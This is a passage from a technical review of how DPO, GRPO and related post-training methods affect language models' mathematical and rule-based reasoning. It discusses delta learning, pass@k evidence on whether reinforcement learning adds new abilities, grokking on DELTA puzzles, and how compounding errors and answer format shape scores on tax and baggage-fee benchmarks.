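*ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, November 2025) lists lower scores after both SFT and DPO on several competition benchmarks, which seems to show that DPO harms mathematical reasoning. Li, Lu and colleagues suggest overfitting or a mismatch between the training examples and the model's usual output as possible reasons. They took these results from *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025), whose own starting scores appear below.

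| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | AIME 2024 | AMC | Olympiad | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 28.7 | 63.3 | 47.0 | 79.6 | 76.0 |
| 1.5B, SFT | 27.7 | 57.2 | 42.5 | 78.8 | 81.4 |
| 1.5B, DPO | 24.0 | 59.0 | 44.0 | 78.6 | 80.2 |
| 7B, before training | 51.3 | 78.9 | 63.1 | 92.0 | 87.0 |
| 7B, SFT | 48.7 | 78.6 | 62.7 | 91.4 | 87.3 |
| 7B, DPO | 53.0 | 77.2 | 60.4 | 90.0 | 86.1 |

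But Han and colleagues were trying to make models reason more briefly. For DPO, they marked the shortest correct solution as better and the longest solution as worse. For SFT, they used only the shortest correct solutions. The lower scores may therefore just mean that the models stopped too early on hard problems.

The smaller model's results fit this explanation. After DPO, its solutions were 10% to 28% shorter on the four benchmarks where its score fell, and 13% longer on GSM8K, where its score rose. Li and colleagues' table is poor evidence about what DPO does with pairs that contrast right and wrong answers.

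### Learning from two weak answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if SFT on the better one would make the model worse.

The researchers first tested this on the number of bold section headings in a reply, which is easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. It wrote 4.4 after SFT on replies with three headings, but 81.1 after DPO on pairs in which three headings were preferred to two, making almost every word a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

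This supports the hypothesis, but it also suggests that preference optimisation may not teach exact rules well, because the model learned to write more headings rather than exactly three. A preference for four reductions over three could similarly teach a model to count more reductions, even though the correct number depends on the income.

The researchers trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on pairs of answers from two small models, always marking the larger model's answer as better. These pairs worked well on mathematics. The researchers compared them with the original Tülu 3 data, for which GPT-4o had ranked answers from much stronger models.

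| Source of the pairs | MATH and GSM8K scores of the model writing the better answers | Tülu's scores after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 31.2 and 76.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 39.6 and 75.7 | 40.9 and 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 63.1 and 77.7 | 42.6 and 83.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 42.6 and 84.2 |

The strongest evidence is the GSM8K result with the Llama pairs, where Tülu improved by 5.5 points even though the model that wrote the better answers was initially slightly weaker than Tülu. The MATH results are a weaker test of the hypothesis because both small models were already better than Tülu on that benchmark.

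Training Tülu to prefer a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to those of its 14- or 32-billion-parameter relatives lowered Tülu's average score, and both kinds of answer became less likely during training. The researchers suggest that Tülu was learning to avoid good behaviour, since even the smaller models' answers were much better than its own.

They also proved a version of the hypothesis for a simple yes-or-no classifier. Let *α*₀, *α*₊ and *α*₋ measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher match a perfect classifier, with 1 for a perfect match. With a suitable amount of training, the student very probably improves if

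$$(\alpha_+ - \alpha_-)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 N$$

where *N* measures how far the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's existing errors. In a model with many parameters, *N* is usually small, because unrelated errors rarely point in the same direction.

Both sides of this condition are discouraging for exact rules. If the teachers score 0.5 and 0.3, the left side is 0.15 for a student at 0.5 but only 0.038 for a student at 0.9, so the useful signal shrinks as the student nears a perfect score. Language models' errors may also be related. Several models could have learned the same smooth 5% approximation of a tax credit, and would then make the same mistake.

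*Olmo 3* used the idea on a larger scale, preferring Qwen3-32B's solutions to those of the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. A development version of the 7-billion-parameter model scored 58.8% on the AIME 2025 competition problems. More SFT on the larger model's solutions lowered this to 52.8%, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 66.3%. In the released model, DPO raised the AIME 2025 score from 57.6% to 62.7% but lowered the MATH score from 94.4% to 92.4%. The result shows that the contrast matters, but it doesn't show that two weak answers are enough, because the better solutions came from a model stronger than the student.

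### Quality or style?

When one model writes all the better answers and another writes all the worse ones, the student can tell them apart by style. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how reliable such a clue is. If a stylistic feature appears in a share *p*₊ of the better answers and *p*₋ of the worse ones, it identifies the better answer with accuracy

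$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\lvert p_+ - p_- \rvert$$

For example, if one model puts its final answer in a box 90% of the time and the other does so 40% of the time, the box alone predicts the better answer in 75% of pairs. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't make the box less predictive.

Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on the same prompts with different sources of answers. Answers from many models, ranked by a language model acting as judge, raised its GSM8K score by 6.3 points. Answers from a single pair of models raised it by only 0.5 points on average and lowered its MATH-500 score by 1.1 points. Using more models without a judge recovered part of the loss for most of the models they tested. The conflict with the earlier Tülu results is unresolved because the studies used different student models and training settings.

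The DPO pairs in *DeonticBench* had this weakness. They paired o3's programs with Qwen's, so the model could have widened the gap between preferred and rejected programs partly by imitating o3's programming style. Pang and colleagues largely avoided the problem by taking both answers from the model being trained, although style can still reveal which answer is right if it correlates with correctness.

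DPO's gains on mathematics may have little to do with which answer is right, even when one model wrote both answers. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B on pairs of solutions that Nemotron-4B had written to the same 3,500 problems, covering every combination of right and wrong. Before this training, the model averaged about 71.1% on mathematics, and even preferring wrong solutions to right ones raised that a little. Preferring right solutions to wrong ones gave the best result, 73.0%, and preferring one wrong solution to another gave the worst, 71.9%.

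Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the useful signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. They had another model rate each solution, and found that the most reliable way to choose pairs was by how much more logically the steps followed from one another in the better solution than in the worse one. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences matched or beat training on all 16,500. This way of choosing pairs is useful for general mathematics, but a solution can follow logically from a misread clause, as the one that ends in $11,662.50 does.

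### What the pairs have to contain

Suppose both answers in a pair are wrong, with one counting three reductions and the other applying a smooth 5%. Marking the first as better could improve a model by teaching it that the deduction shrinks in steps, but nothing in the pair shows that part of a thousand counts as a whole one. Training might happen to make "four", the correct count, more likely, but any other change that widened the gap between the two answers equally would lower the loss by the same amount.

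A model can still end up better than both answers, as Tülu did on GSM8K. Tülu already solved 76% of those problems, so the pairs probably strengthened methods it had and didn't need to supply new ones. *Olmo 3* reports that DPO also raised pass@k (the chance that at least one of several attempts is right) on AIME, and takes this as a sign that the model could solve new problems. But the better solutions in its pairs came from a stronger model and may have contained methods that the student lacked.

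In *DeonticBench*, the better answer was a program that printed the correct tax, so a missing procedure probably doesn't explain why DPO helped so little there. A missing procedure is a more serious limit when developers have only the model's own attempts. When all 30 of the model's solutions to a GSM8K problem were wrong, Pang and colleagues used a solution written by a person. Without one, their method would have skipped the problem.

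## When can group-relative reinforcement learning find a procedure the model lacks?

Group-relative reinforcement learning (GRPO) trains a model on its own attempts and needs no worked solutions, so the model could in principle discover a procedure that none of its training examples contain. But GRPO can reinforce a correct answer only after the model has produced one, and a model that lacks the procedure may never do so.

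### How GRPO updates a model

In GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the model writes a group of *G* rollouts for each question, and each rollout earns a reward *R*. The advantage of rollout *i* is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

Training makes a rollout's tokens more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The group's average reward replaces the second network that PPO trains to estimate the expected reward. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that, with enough data, using this average works as well as knowing the true expected reward.

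Each token *t* of rollout *i* contributes the term

$$m_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \rho'_{i,t}\hat{A}_i\big)$$

where *ρ* is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the rollout, and *ρ*′ is the same ratio clipped to the range from 1 − *ε* to 1 + *ε*. If *T*ᵢ is the number of tokens in rollout *i*, the objective for one question, which training tries to increase, is

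$$\mathcal{J} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i,t}\frac{m_{i,t}}{T_i} - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

The last term is a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model, and some recent training runs leave it out.

Clipping limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. Suppose the model gave the word "four" a probability of 30% when it wrote a successful rollout, and *ε* is 0.2. Once training has raised that probability to 36%, the token's term stops growing, so it has no further effect. In an unsuccessful rollout, the term stops lowering the probability once it reaches 24%. The next batch starts from the new probabilities.

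Learning from failed attempts may matter more than clipping. In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 1,800 grade-school mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged 19.8% on five English mathematics tests before training, 25.6% after GRPO and 26.5% after a version without clipping. When training ignored all negative advantages, the model averaged 17.0%, less than before training.

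Dr. GRPO, the variant used in *DeonticBench*, comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). Besides dropping the two divisions, the form that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives has no penalty for leaving the reference model:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{Dr}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i,t} m_{i,t}, \qquad \text{with } \hat{A}_i = R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)$$

Ordinary GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length. Each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty that a token in a 100-token wrong answer gets, so GRPO does less to discourage long wrong answers.

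Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If one rollout in sixteen succeeds, its advantage is 3.9 under GRPO, compared with 1.0 for each success in a group where half succeed. Under Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, these advantages are 0.94 and 0.5.

According to *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026), Dr. GRPO in effect maximises the average success rate, *p*, so a given improvement counts equally on every question. For very large groups, ordinary GRPO instead maximises the average of 2 arcsin √*p*, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. The slope of that function is

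$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

which is about 10 at a success rate of 1% and 2 at a success rate of 50%. Ordinary GRPO therefore puts about five times as much weight on a small improvement at 1%. With groups of five the advantage almost disappears, because most groups at 1% contain no success at all.

### When every rollout gets the same reward

If all the rollouts for a question earn the same reward, whether 0 or 1, each reward equals the group's average and every advantage is 0. The question then affects the model only through the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which does not depend on whether the answers are correct.

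With a success rate of *p*, the probability that a whole group fails is (1 − *p*)ᴳ.

| Success rate | All five rollouts fail | All sixteen fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98.4% |
| 1% | 95.1% | 85.1% |
| 10% | 59.0% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 3.1% | under 0.01% |

If a model's success rate on a question is 1%, a group needs 69 rollouts to have an even chance of containing a success, and if the rate is zero, no group is large enough. GRPO therefore learns least from the questions most likely to require a new method, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

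### Does training add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Much of the evidence comes from pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a researcher samples *n* answers to a question and *c* are correct, the usual estimate is

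$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, is 99.4%. If the model solves one problem 80% of the time after training and never solves the other, its pass@1 rises to 40% and its pass@256 falls to 50%.

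Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. With 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the Minerva mathematics problems than its trained version. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell as training continued.

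The result could be misleading if base models guess more answers. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. On a yes-or-no question about a tax claim, ten coin flips would include the right answer 99.9% of the time, which makes pass@k nearly useless there. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass every test.

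They conclude that reinforcement learning is limited to methods the base model already has, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions can add new ones. Part of their evidence is that the base model gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems. Their results support a narrower claim, limited to the training runs they examined, which mostly used ordinary collections of mathematics and programming problems.

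Some researchers think those runs were too short. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports gains of 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles after prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Higher scores alone don't settle the dispute, since a model that only became more reliable would also score higher. ProRL, a related project, reported that long training expanded the range of problems a model could solve in tasks where it started out weak, such as puzzles with shapes made of letters.

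Tests from 2026 mostly confirm Yue's result for standard mathematics. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per problem from two base models and their GRPO-trained versions on 120 AIME problems.

| Attempts per problem | Qwen3-4B, base | Qwen3-4B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, base | Qwen3-8B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.8% | 28.3% |
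| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 38.6% | 50.1% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 57.4% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

By 256 attempts, the trained models no longer outperformed the base models, although guessing may have helped the base models. In 16 attempts at a problem, the smaller base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers, and its trained version gave 8.0.

Two smaller tests support the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model answered incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that an untrained Qwen3-14B solved more of 30 mathematics problems within 64 attempts than its trained version did. The paper calls this result decisive, but 30 problems are too few to justify that claim.

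Zhang and colleagues also tested how much of the improvement came from a few choices of wording. Making the smaller base model begin with "Alright", as its trained version always did, raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training. They then had the base model write each answer but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected only 4% of tokens and recovered about 90% of the gain.

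With 256 attempts, this combination solved 67.5% of the problems, more than the trained model's 61.4%. Training had therefore taught the model choices that were useful on problems it still couldn't solve by itself. The combination's lead over the base model could be chance, so the result doesn't show that these solutions were beyond the base model. No finite number of failures proves that a model could never produce a solution.

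### A puzzle the model never solved

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can add an ability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which introduces DELTA, a set of programming tasks designed to test this. Most mathematics benchmarks mix easy and hard problems on many topics, so a new ability on a few hard ones barely changes the average score. DELTA groups tasks that need the same method into families, so researchers can train and test a model on a single family it can't solve.

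One group of families comes from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols, and the player builds a factory from two kinds of part. One kind removes a symbol from the front of the tape and directs the robot according to the symbol's colour. The other adds a symbol to the end. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for describing these factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining.

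They concentrated on a family called HAS, in which the factory must accept every tape that contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. They then trained it on 742 puzzles, with 16 rollouts per puzzle and 48 puzzles per update, using three reward schemes:

- **Full success only.** A program earned 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. Training stalled, because no rollout earned anything.
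- **Partial credit only.** A program earned the share of tests it passed. The reward rose for about 100 updates and then levelled off, while fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test.
- **Partial credit, then full success only.** After the switch to the strict reward, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test for about 450 updates. The success rate then rose abruptly, and the trained model solved 100% of the test puzzles.

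Partial credit probably levelled off because a program can pass many tests without using the right method. For example, if most of the test tapes lack the sequence, a factory that rejects every robot scores well. After the switch to the strict reward, such programs no longer scored well.

The long wait is also understandable. At a success rate of 0.1%, the 768 rollouts in each update would include less than one complete success on average, or about 350 over 450 updates. Each success made the next one slightly more likely, until successes were common enough for most groups to contain one.

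Sun and colleagues call this sudden improvement after a long period of apparent failure "grokking", a term other researchers had applied to small networks. They saw it again with a 14-billion-parameter model on the same family, and with the smaller model on another *Manufactoria* family, but performance on that second family collapsed when training continued for too long. On a harder family called PREPEND, however, partial credit rose a little and levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

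This result is hard to reconcile with the view that reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, but the original model's success rate may not have been zero. If the model failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, its success rate could still have been as high as about 0.02%. The difference hardly matters in practice, because a user would almost never have seen the model solve one of these puzzles before training.

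Applying the same approach to a tax bill would require a partial score that rises as the model gets closer to the right method. Closeness to the correct figure wouldn't work as that score. In the running example, the three-step reading is closer to the statute than the smooth 5% reading, but it misses the correct tax by $12.50 rather than $6.25. Scoring intermediate results, such as the number of reductions, would work better. *DeonticBench* gave partial credit only to programs that crashed, so a program that got most of a tax calculation right earned nothing.

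### What transferred to new problems

Sun and colleagues studied transfer with a different task, so their results don't show whether the method learned for HAS works elsewhere. In this task, the model writes a program that simulates a ball bouncing inside a polygon and reports the ball's position at a given time. Before training, the model could already solve some of the easiest versions. It then trained with only the strict reward on 6,000 basic problems from six families, each with its own complication, such as gravity, a rotating container or several balls. Its success rate jumped after about 200 updates.

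| Test problems | Programs fully correct after training |
|---|---|
| Basic problems, as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy (slightly harder than training) | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Under 10% |
| Two familiar complications combined | 60–70% |
| Qualitatively new motion | Near zero |

The harder problems had faster balls, tighter containers and polygons with more sides. Before training, the model had rarely solved any of them.

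The result for combined complications is encouraging for rule-based work, where a case often involves several rules that the model has practised separately. However, Sun and colleagues warn that parts of a simulation program fit together easily. The code for moving a container can be separate from the code for applying gravity, whereas a tax deduction may change which other rules apply.

The qualitatively new problems used special starting conditions that made the ball repeat exactly the same path. A general simulation would handle these too. The failures suggest that the model's programs worked for typical motion but were not correct in general, or that rounding errors built up over time.

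### Building a procedure from known steps

DELTA shows that a model can acquire a method, but not which existing abilities the method builds on. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, investigated this by training a small model from scratch, so that they controlled everything it had learned. They trained it to rewrite strings of letters using fixed rules. For instance, with the rules "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a", "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a".

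The model was then trained with GRPO, with a reward for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts such as turning "bae" directly into "a". With 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups. After GRPO, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

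Because the researchers knew all the rules, they could check every step. The model first became better at single rules. It began to combine them into valid shortcuts only after thousands of updates, and then reused those shortcuts. The reward depended only on the final letter and the format of the steps, so invalid shortcuts could also have earned it.

Rejection fine-tuning, which applies SFT to the model's own successful rollouts, improved the model faster than GRPO at first, but then progress stopped and the model wrote many more invalid shortcuts. Rejection fine-tuning copies everything in a successful rollout, including any invalid step that did no harm. GRPO also uses failed rollouts, so it discourages steps that appear more often in them than in successful ones.

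The shortcuts emerged only when pretraining had included several reductions in a row. A model pretrained on equally many reductions, but with fewer in a row, didn't develop them reliably, even though it had learned each rule separately.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. They gave the logical operations arbitrary names and used SFT to teach the model what each one did, but not how to combine steps. This model solved 39 of 40 circuits when a step-by-step solution fitted within the length limit, but rarely solved circuits that needed longer solutions, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with only 16 attempts each. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly used a shortcut it had never needed in training.

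These experiments show that GRPO can build a procedure the model almost never used before. But the difficulty came from the length limit, so the new procedures were mainly shorter ways to do what the model could already do one step at a time. Calculating taxpayers' bills is a different problem if the model misunderstands one of the steps. The training problems for the string task also ranged from easy to hard, and 60% had a solution within the limit, so the model had something to learn from at the start.

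### Helping a model reach its first success

The simplest way to deal with groups in which every rollout fails is to leave them out. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does this with "dynamic sampling", which replaces questions whose rollouts all get the same reward with other questions. This fills each update with questions the model can learn from, but it can't help with a question the model never solves unless training on the others eventually makes that question solvable.

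Using a curriculum, where the model trains on easier problems first, is a more deliberate way of relying on the same assumption. In the multiplication experiments, practice on short numbers helped with slightly longer ones. In DELTA, Sun and colleagues used a curriculum instead of partial credit for the HAS puzzles. They first trained the model on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. The model went on to solve nearly all the HAS puzzles when the intermediate family involved matching patterns of colours, but made little progress when it involved treating the colours as binary numbers. The easier problems therefore have to share a method with the hard ones, and people may not be able to judge in advance whether they do.

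Cai and colleagues combine a curriculum with help from a stronger model. They sample 256 attempts at each problem to identify those the model rarely or never solves. A teacher model then writes solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the model can solve. They train the model on these solutions with SFT, then continue GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points above the base models' across five models and three mathematics tests, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points. The approach needs a teacher that can solve the problems, so the gain doesn't show that GRPO would have found the methods by itself.

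Worked examples in the prompt can also produce the first successes. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) added two solved examples to half of the training prompts at the start and gradually reduced that share to zero. The final models had to answer without examples.

| Qwen2.5-3B, no examples at test time | GRPO | GRPO with fading examples |
|---|---|---|
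| Sorting words | 53.3% | 75.7% |
| Making 24 from four numbers | 48.0% | 60.7% |
| Transforming a grid of numbers | 6.0% | 8.0% |

The method also raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate in Q, an unusual programming language, from 5.0% to 26.3%. It depends on the model already being able to use an example, and on the example resembling the problem. With RLOO, a different reinforcement learning method, fading out the examples raised the score for sorting words from 20.3% to 67.3%, but lowered the score for transforming grids from 8.7% to 1.7%.

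Fading examples would suit the baggage-fee task in *DeonticBench* better than its tax task. With examples, the untrained model's success rate was 15.9% on the hard baggage cases but only 1.3% on the hard tax cases. At those rates, a group of five rollouts would contain at least one success 58% of the time on the baggage cases and 6% of the time on the tax cases.

A hint can reveal part of the solution to the problem itself instead of giving examples of other problems. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), Phan, Hegde and colleagues divide each reference solution into segments. They show the model one more segment the next time it attempts a problem if every rollout failed, and one fewer if any succeeded. They keep an answer produced with a hint only if it receives a higher reward than every answer produced without one, and then train the model to give that answer to the prompt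 without the hint.

Hints help if they raise the chance of success. Suppose a model succeeds 1% of the time unaided and 20% of the time with a hint. A group of ten unaided rollouts has a 9.6% chance of including at least one success. If five of the ten get the hint, the chance rises to 68.8%. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 26.8 on four mathematics benchmarks after training with hints, compared with 19.7 after ordinary GRPO.

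The method requires a reference solution for every problem, but the solution can contain some errors. In a simulation where some reference steps were wrong, ordinary GRPO scored 0% on hard problems, copying the reference solutions scored 12.8%, and selective hints scored 99.5%. When the model always saw the full solution during training, it learned to copy the answer and did no better than chance when the solution was absent.

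That risk matters for tax calculations. A full worked solution to the running example contains the figure $11,675. A model could misread "or part thereof" and still copy that figure, in which case training would reinforce the misreading.

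## Why do some tasks improve while others stay near zero?

Dou and colleagues combined SFT, DPO and Dr. GRPO, which raised their model's accuracy on baggage fees from 15.9% to 60.4% when the prompt included worked examples. The same training left accuracy on tax amounts at 4.8%, while scores on yes-or-no questions mostly rose. This pattern could arise because errors accumulate over long calculations, scoring rules penalise some failures less than others, tasks fail at different steps, or an output format suits one task better than another.

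### Small errors add up

If an answer depends on *n* independent steps and a model gets each right with probability *p*, the whole answer is right with probability *p*ⁿ. Now suppose that a yes-or-no question needs the same steps and that any slip turns the answer into a coin flip. The probability of a correct answer is then

$$p^n + \frac{1 - p^n}{2} = \frac{1 + p^n}{2}$$

With 20 steps, the formulas give these results:

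| Accuracy per step | Exact amount correct | Yes-or-no answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 51% |
| 90% | 12% | 56% |
| 95% | 36% | 68% |
| 98% | 67% | 83% |
| 99% | 82% | 91% |

A score near zero can hide progress. Raising accuracy per step from 70% to 80% removes a third of the errors, but the share of correct amounts rises only from 0.1% to 1%. A test with 35 tax cases would almost certainly not detect that increase.

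Accumulated error doesn't explain why yes-or-no questions would benefit more from training. Guessing raises their starting score, but each gain is only half as large as the gain on questions that ask for exact amounts.

Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy per rule and per answer on problems using real tax rules. On the easiest problems, with one solved example in the prompt, all six models applied nearly every relevant rule but applied some of them wrongly. If the formula holds, the implied number of steps is *n* = log(share of correct answers) / log(share of rules applied correctly).

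| Model | Rules applied correctly | Correct answers | Implied steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 92.3% | 11% | 28 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 93.1% | 17% | 25 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 94.1% | 24% | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 57% | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 64% | 21 |
| o1-preview | 99.2% | 68% | 48 |

The first five models differ greatly in accuracy, but the implied number of steps is similar for each, so accumulated error explains their scores well. The implied number for o1-preview is much higher, but it is very sensitive to measurement error. It would be about 26 if the model had applied 98.5% of the rules correctly. A measurement error of that size is plausible because Zhou and colleagues relied on GPT-4o to extract the steps from each answer.

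### When the steps aren't independent

The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects a mistake. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how well these assumptions hold for language models. They gave each model a list pairing common words with whole numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or interpretation of rules.

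Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, but fewer than half its runs were still free of errors after 15 turns. If its accuracy had been constant, it would have been about 95.5% or less per turn, so it must have fallen during the runs. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the earlier answers contained, the more often the models were wrong at turn 100. Larger models had this problem too, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not.

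Dependence between errors can also raise the final score. Suppose a model gets every step wrong in 5% of cases and every step right in the others. Its accuracy per step and its share of correct answers are both 95%, whereas the formula gives 36% correct answers for 20 steps.

*LEAD* (2026) notes that larger models are more accurate at each step but that their errors still compound. The number of steps a model can manage varies widely, however. Sinha tested how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. With written reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Without it, even the largest models failed beyond six. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. When strong models get a tax bill wrong, then, it is probably because some of the steps are hard, and not only because there are many of them.

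The baggage and tax scores allow a rough check of the same point for the fine-tuned model. Suppose the steps in both tasks are equally difficult and a tax bill has more of them. The untrained scores of 15.9% for baggage and 1.3% for tax then imply that a tax bill has about 2.4 times as many steps, because 0.159^2.36 ≈ 0.013. After training, the baggage score was 60.4%, so the tax score should have reached about 30% (0.604^2.36 ≈ 0.30). It was 4.8%, with a confidence interval ending at 14.3%. Accumulated error can explain why tax started lower, but training must also have improved the individual tax steps less than the baggage steps.

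### What a working program is worth

A program that runs with random logic will almost never print the right tax amount, but it will be right half the time on a balanced yes-or-no task. Training that only stops programs from crashing can therefore raise yes-or-no scores a great deal while leaving scores on tax amounts near zero.

Guessing at random scores about 50 macro-F1 on a balanced task, and always giving the same answer scores 33. Since *DeonticBench* counts unusable outputs as wrong, a model whose programs always crash scores 0.

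The hard immigration set has 14 accepted and 14 dismissed appeals, so guessing would score about 50%. With examples in the prompt, the score rose from 10.3 before training to 46.4 after all three methods, which is still no better than guessing. If the programs that ran were right half the time both before and after training, a rise from 21% to 93% in the share of programs that run would produce the whole gain. This is an inference, because Dou and colleagues don't report crash rates for the trained versions. Better reasoning may account for part of the rise.

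Other scores support the inference. Without examples, the untrained model already scored 42.8 on the same appeals, and no trained version exceeded 48.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 63.0 when it wrote programs without examples but 7.2 when it answered directly. It is unlikely to have misjudged nearly every appeal in ordinary language, so the scoring program probably could not read most of those answers.

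These scores are harder to interpret because the hard set contains only cases that o3, GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed at least once. Random guessing still scores about 50 on a balanced set chosen this way, but a model that makes the same systematic errors as those models can score much lower. On the hard tax claims, GPT-5.2 scored 25.8 when answering directly, while the untrained Qwen2.5-32B scored 62.8. A rise towards 50 may therefore mean only that a model's errors have become less systematic.

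### How much of a gain is format?

Similar gains are common elsewhere. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each with a base model and a version trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Lyu scored the same multiple-choice answers twice, once with answer-reading code from public repositories and once with a program that accepts an answer either in a marked box or in the surrounding text.

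Training raised measured accuracy outside mathematics by an average of 22.5 points when the public code scored the answers, but by only 4.0 points with the more tolerant program. The trained models put their answers in a box much more often, and most of the public code checked the box first. This change in format accounted for 82% of the reported gain, or 77% when other language models read the answers. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from format, so the share found in one training run can't be assumed to hold for another.

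Changes in answer format can account for gains in mathematics too. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that after GRPO on grade-school problems, one model's MATH-500 accuracy rose by 13 percentage points under strict scoring but only 3 under lenient scoring.

*Learning on the Job* (2025) gives a way to discount such gains. If *A* is the share of answers scored as correct and *W* the share in a readable form, the real improvement is at least

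$$A_{\text{after}} - \frac{A_{\text{before}}}{W_{\text{before}}}$$

provided that readable answers are at least as likely to be right as unreadable ones. For baggage fees, if half of the untrained model's programs had run, the formula would attribute at least 28.6 of the 44.5 points gained to better reasoning. If only a quarter had run, it would guarantee no improvement at all. Reporting the share of working programs before and after training would settle much of this uncertainty.

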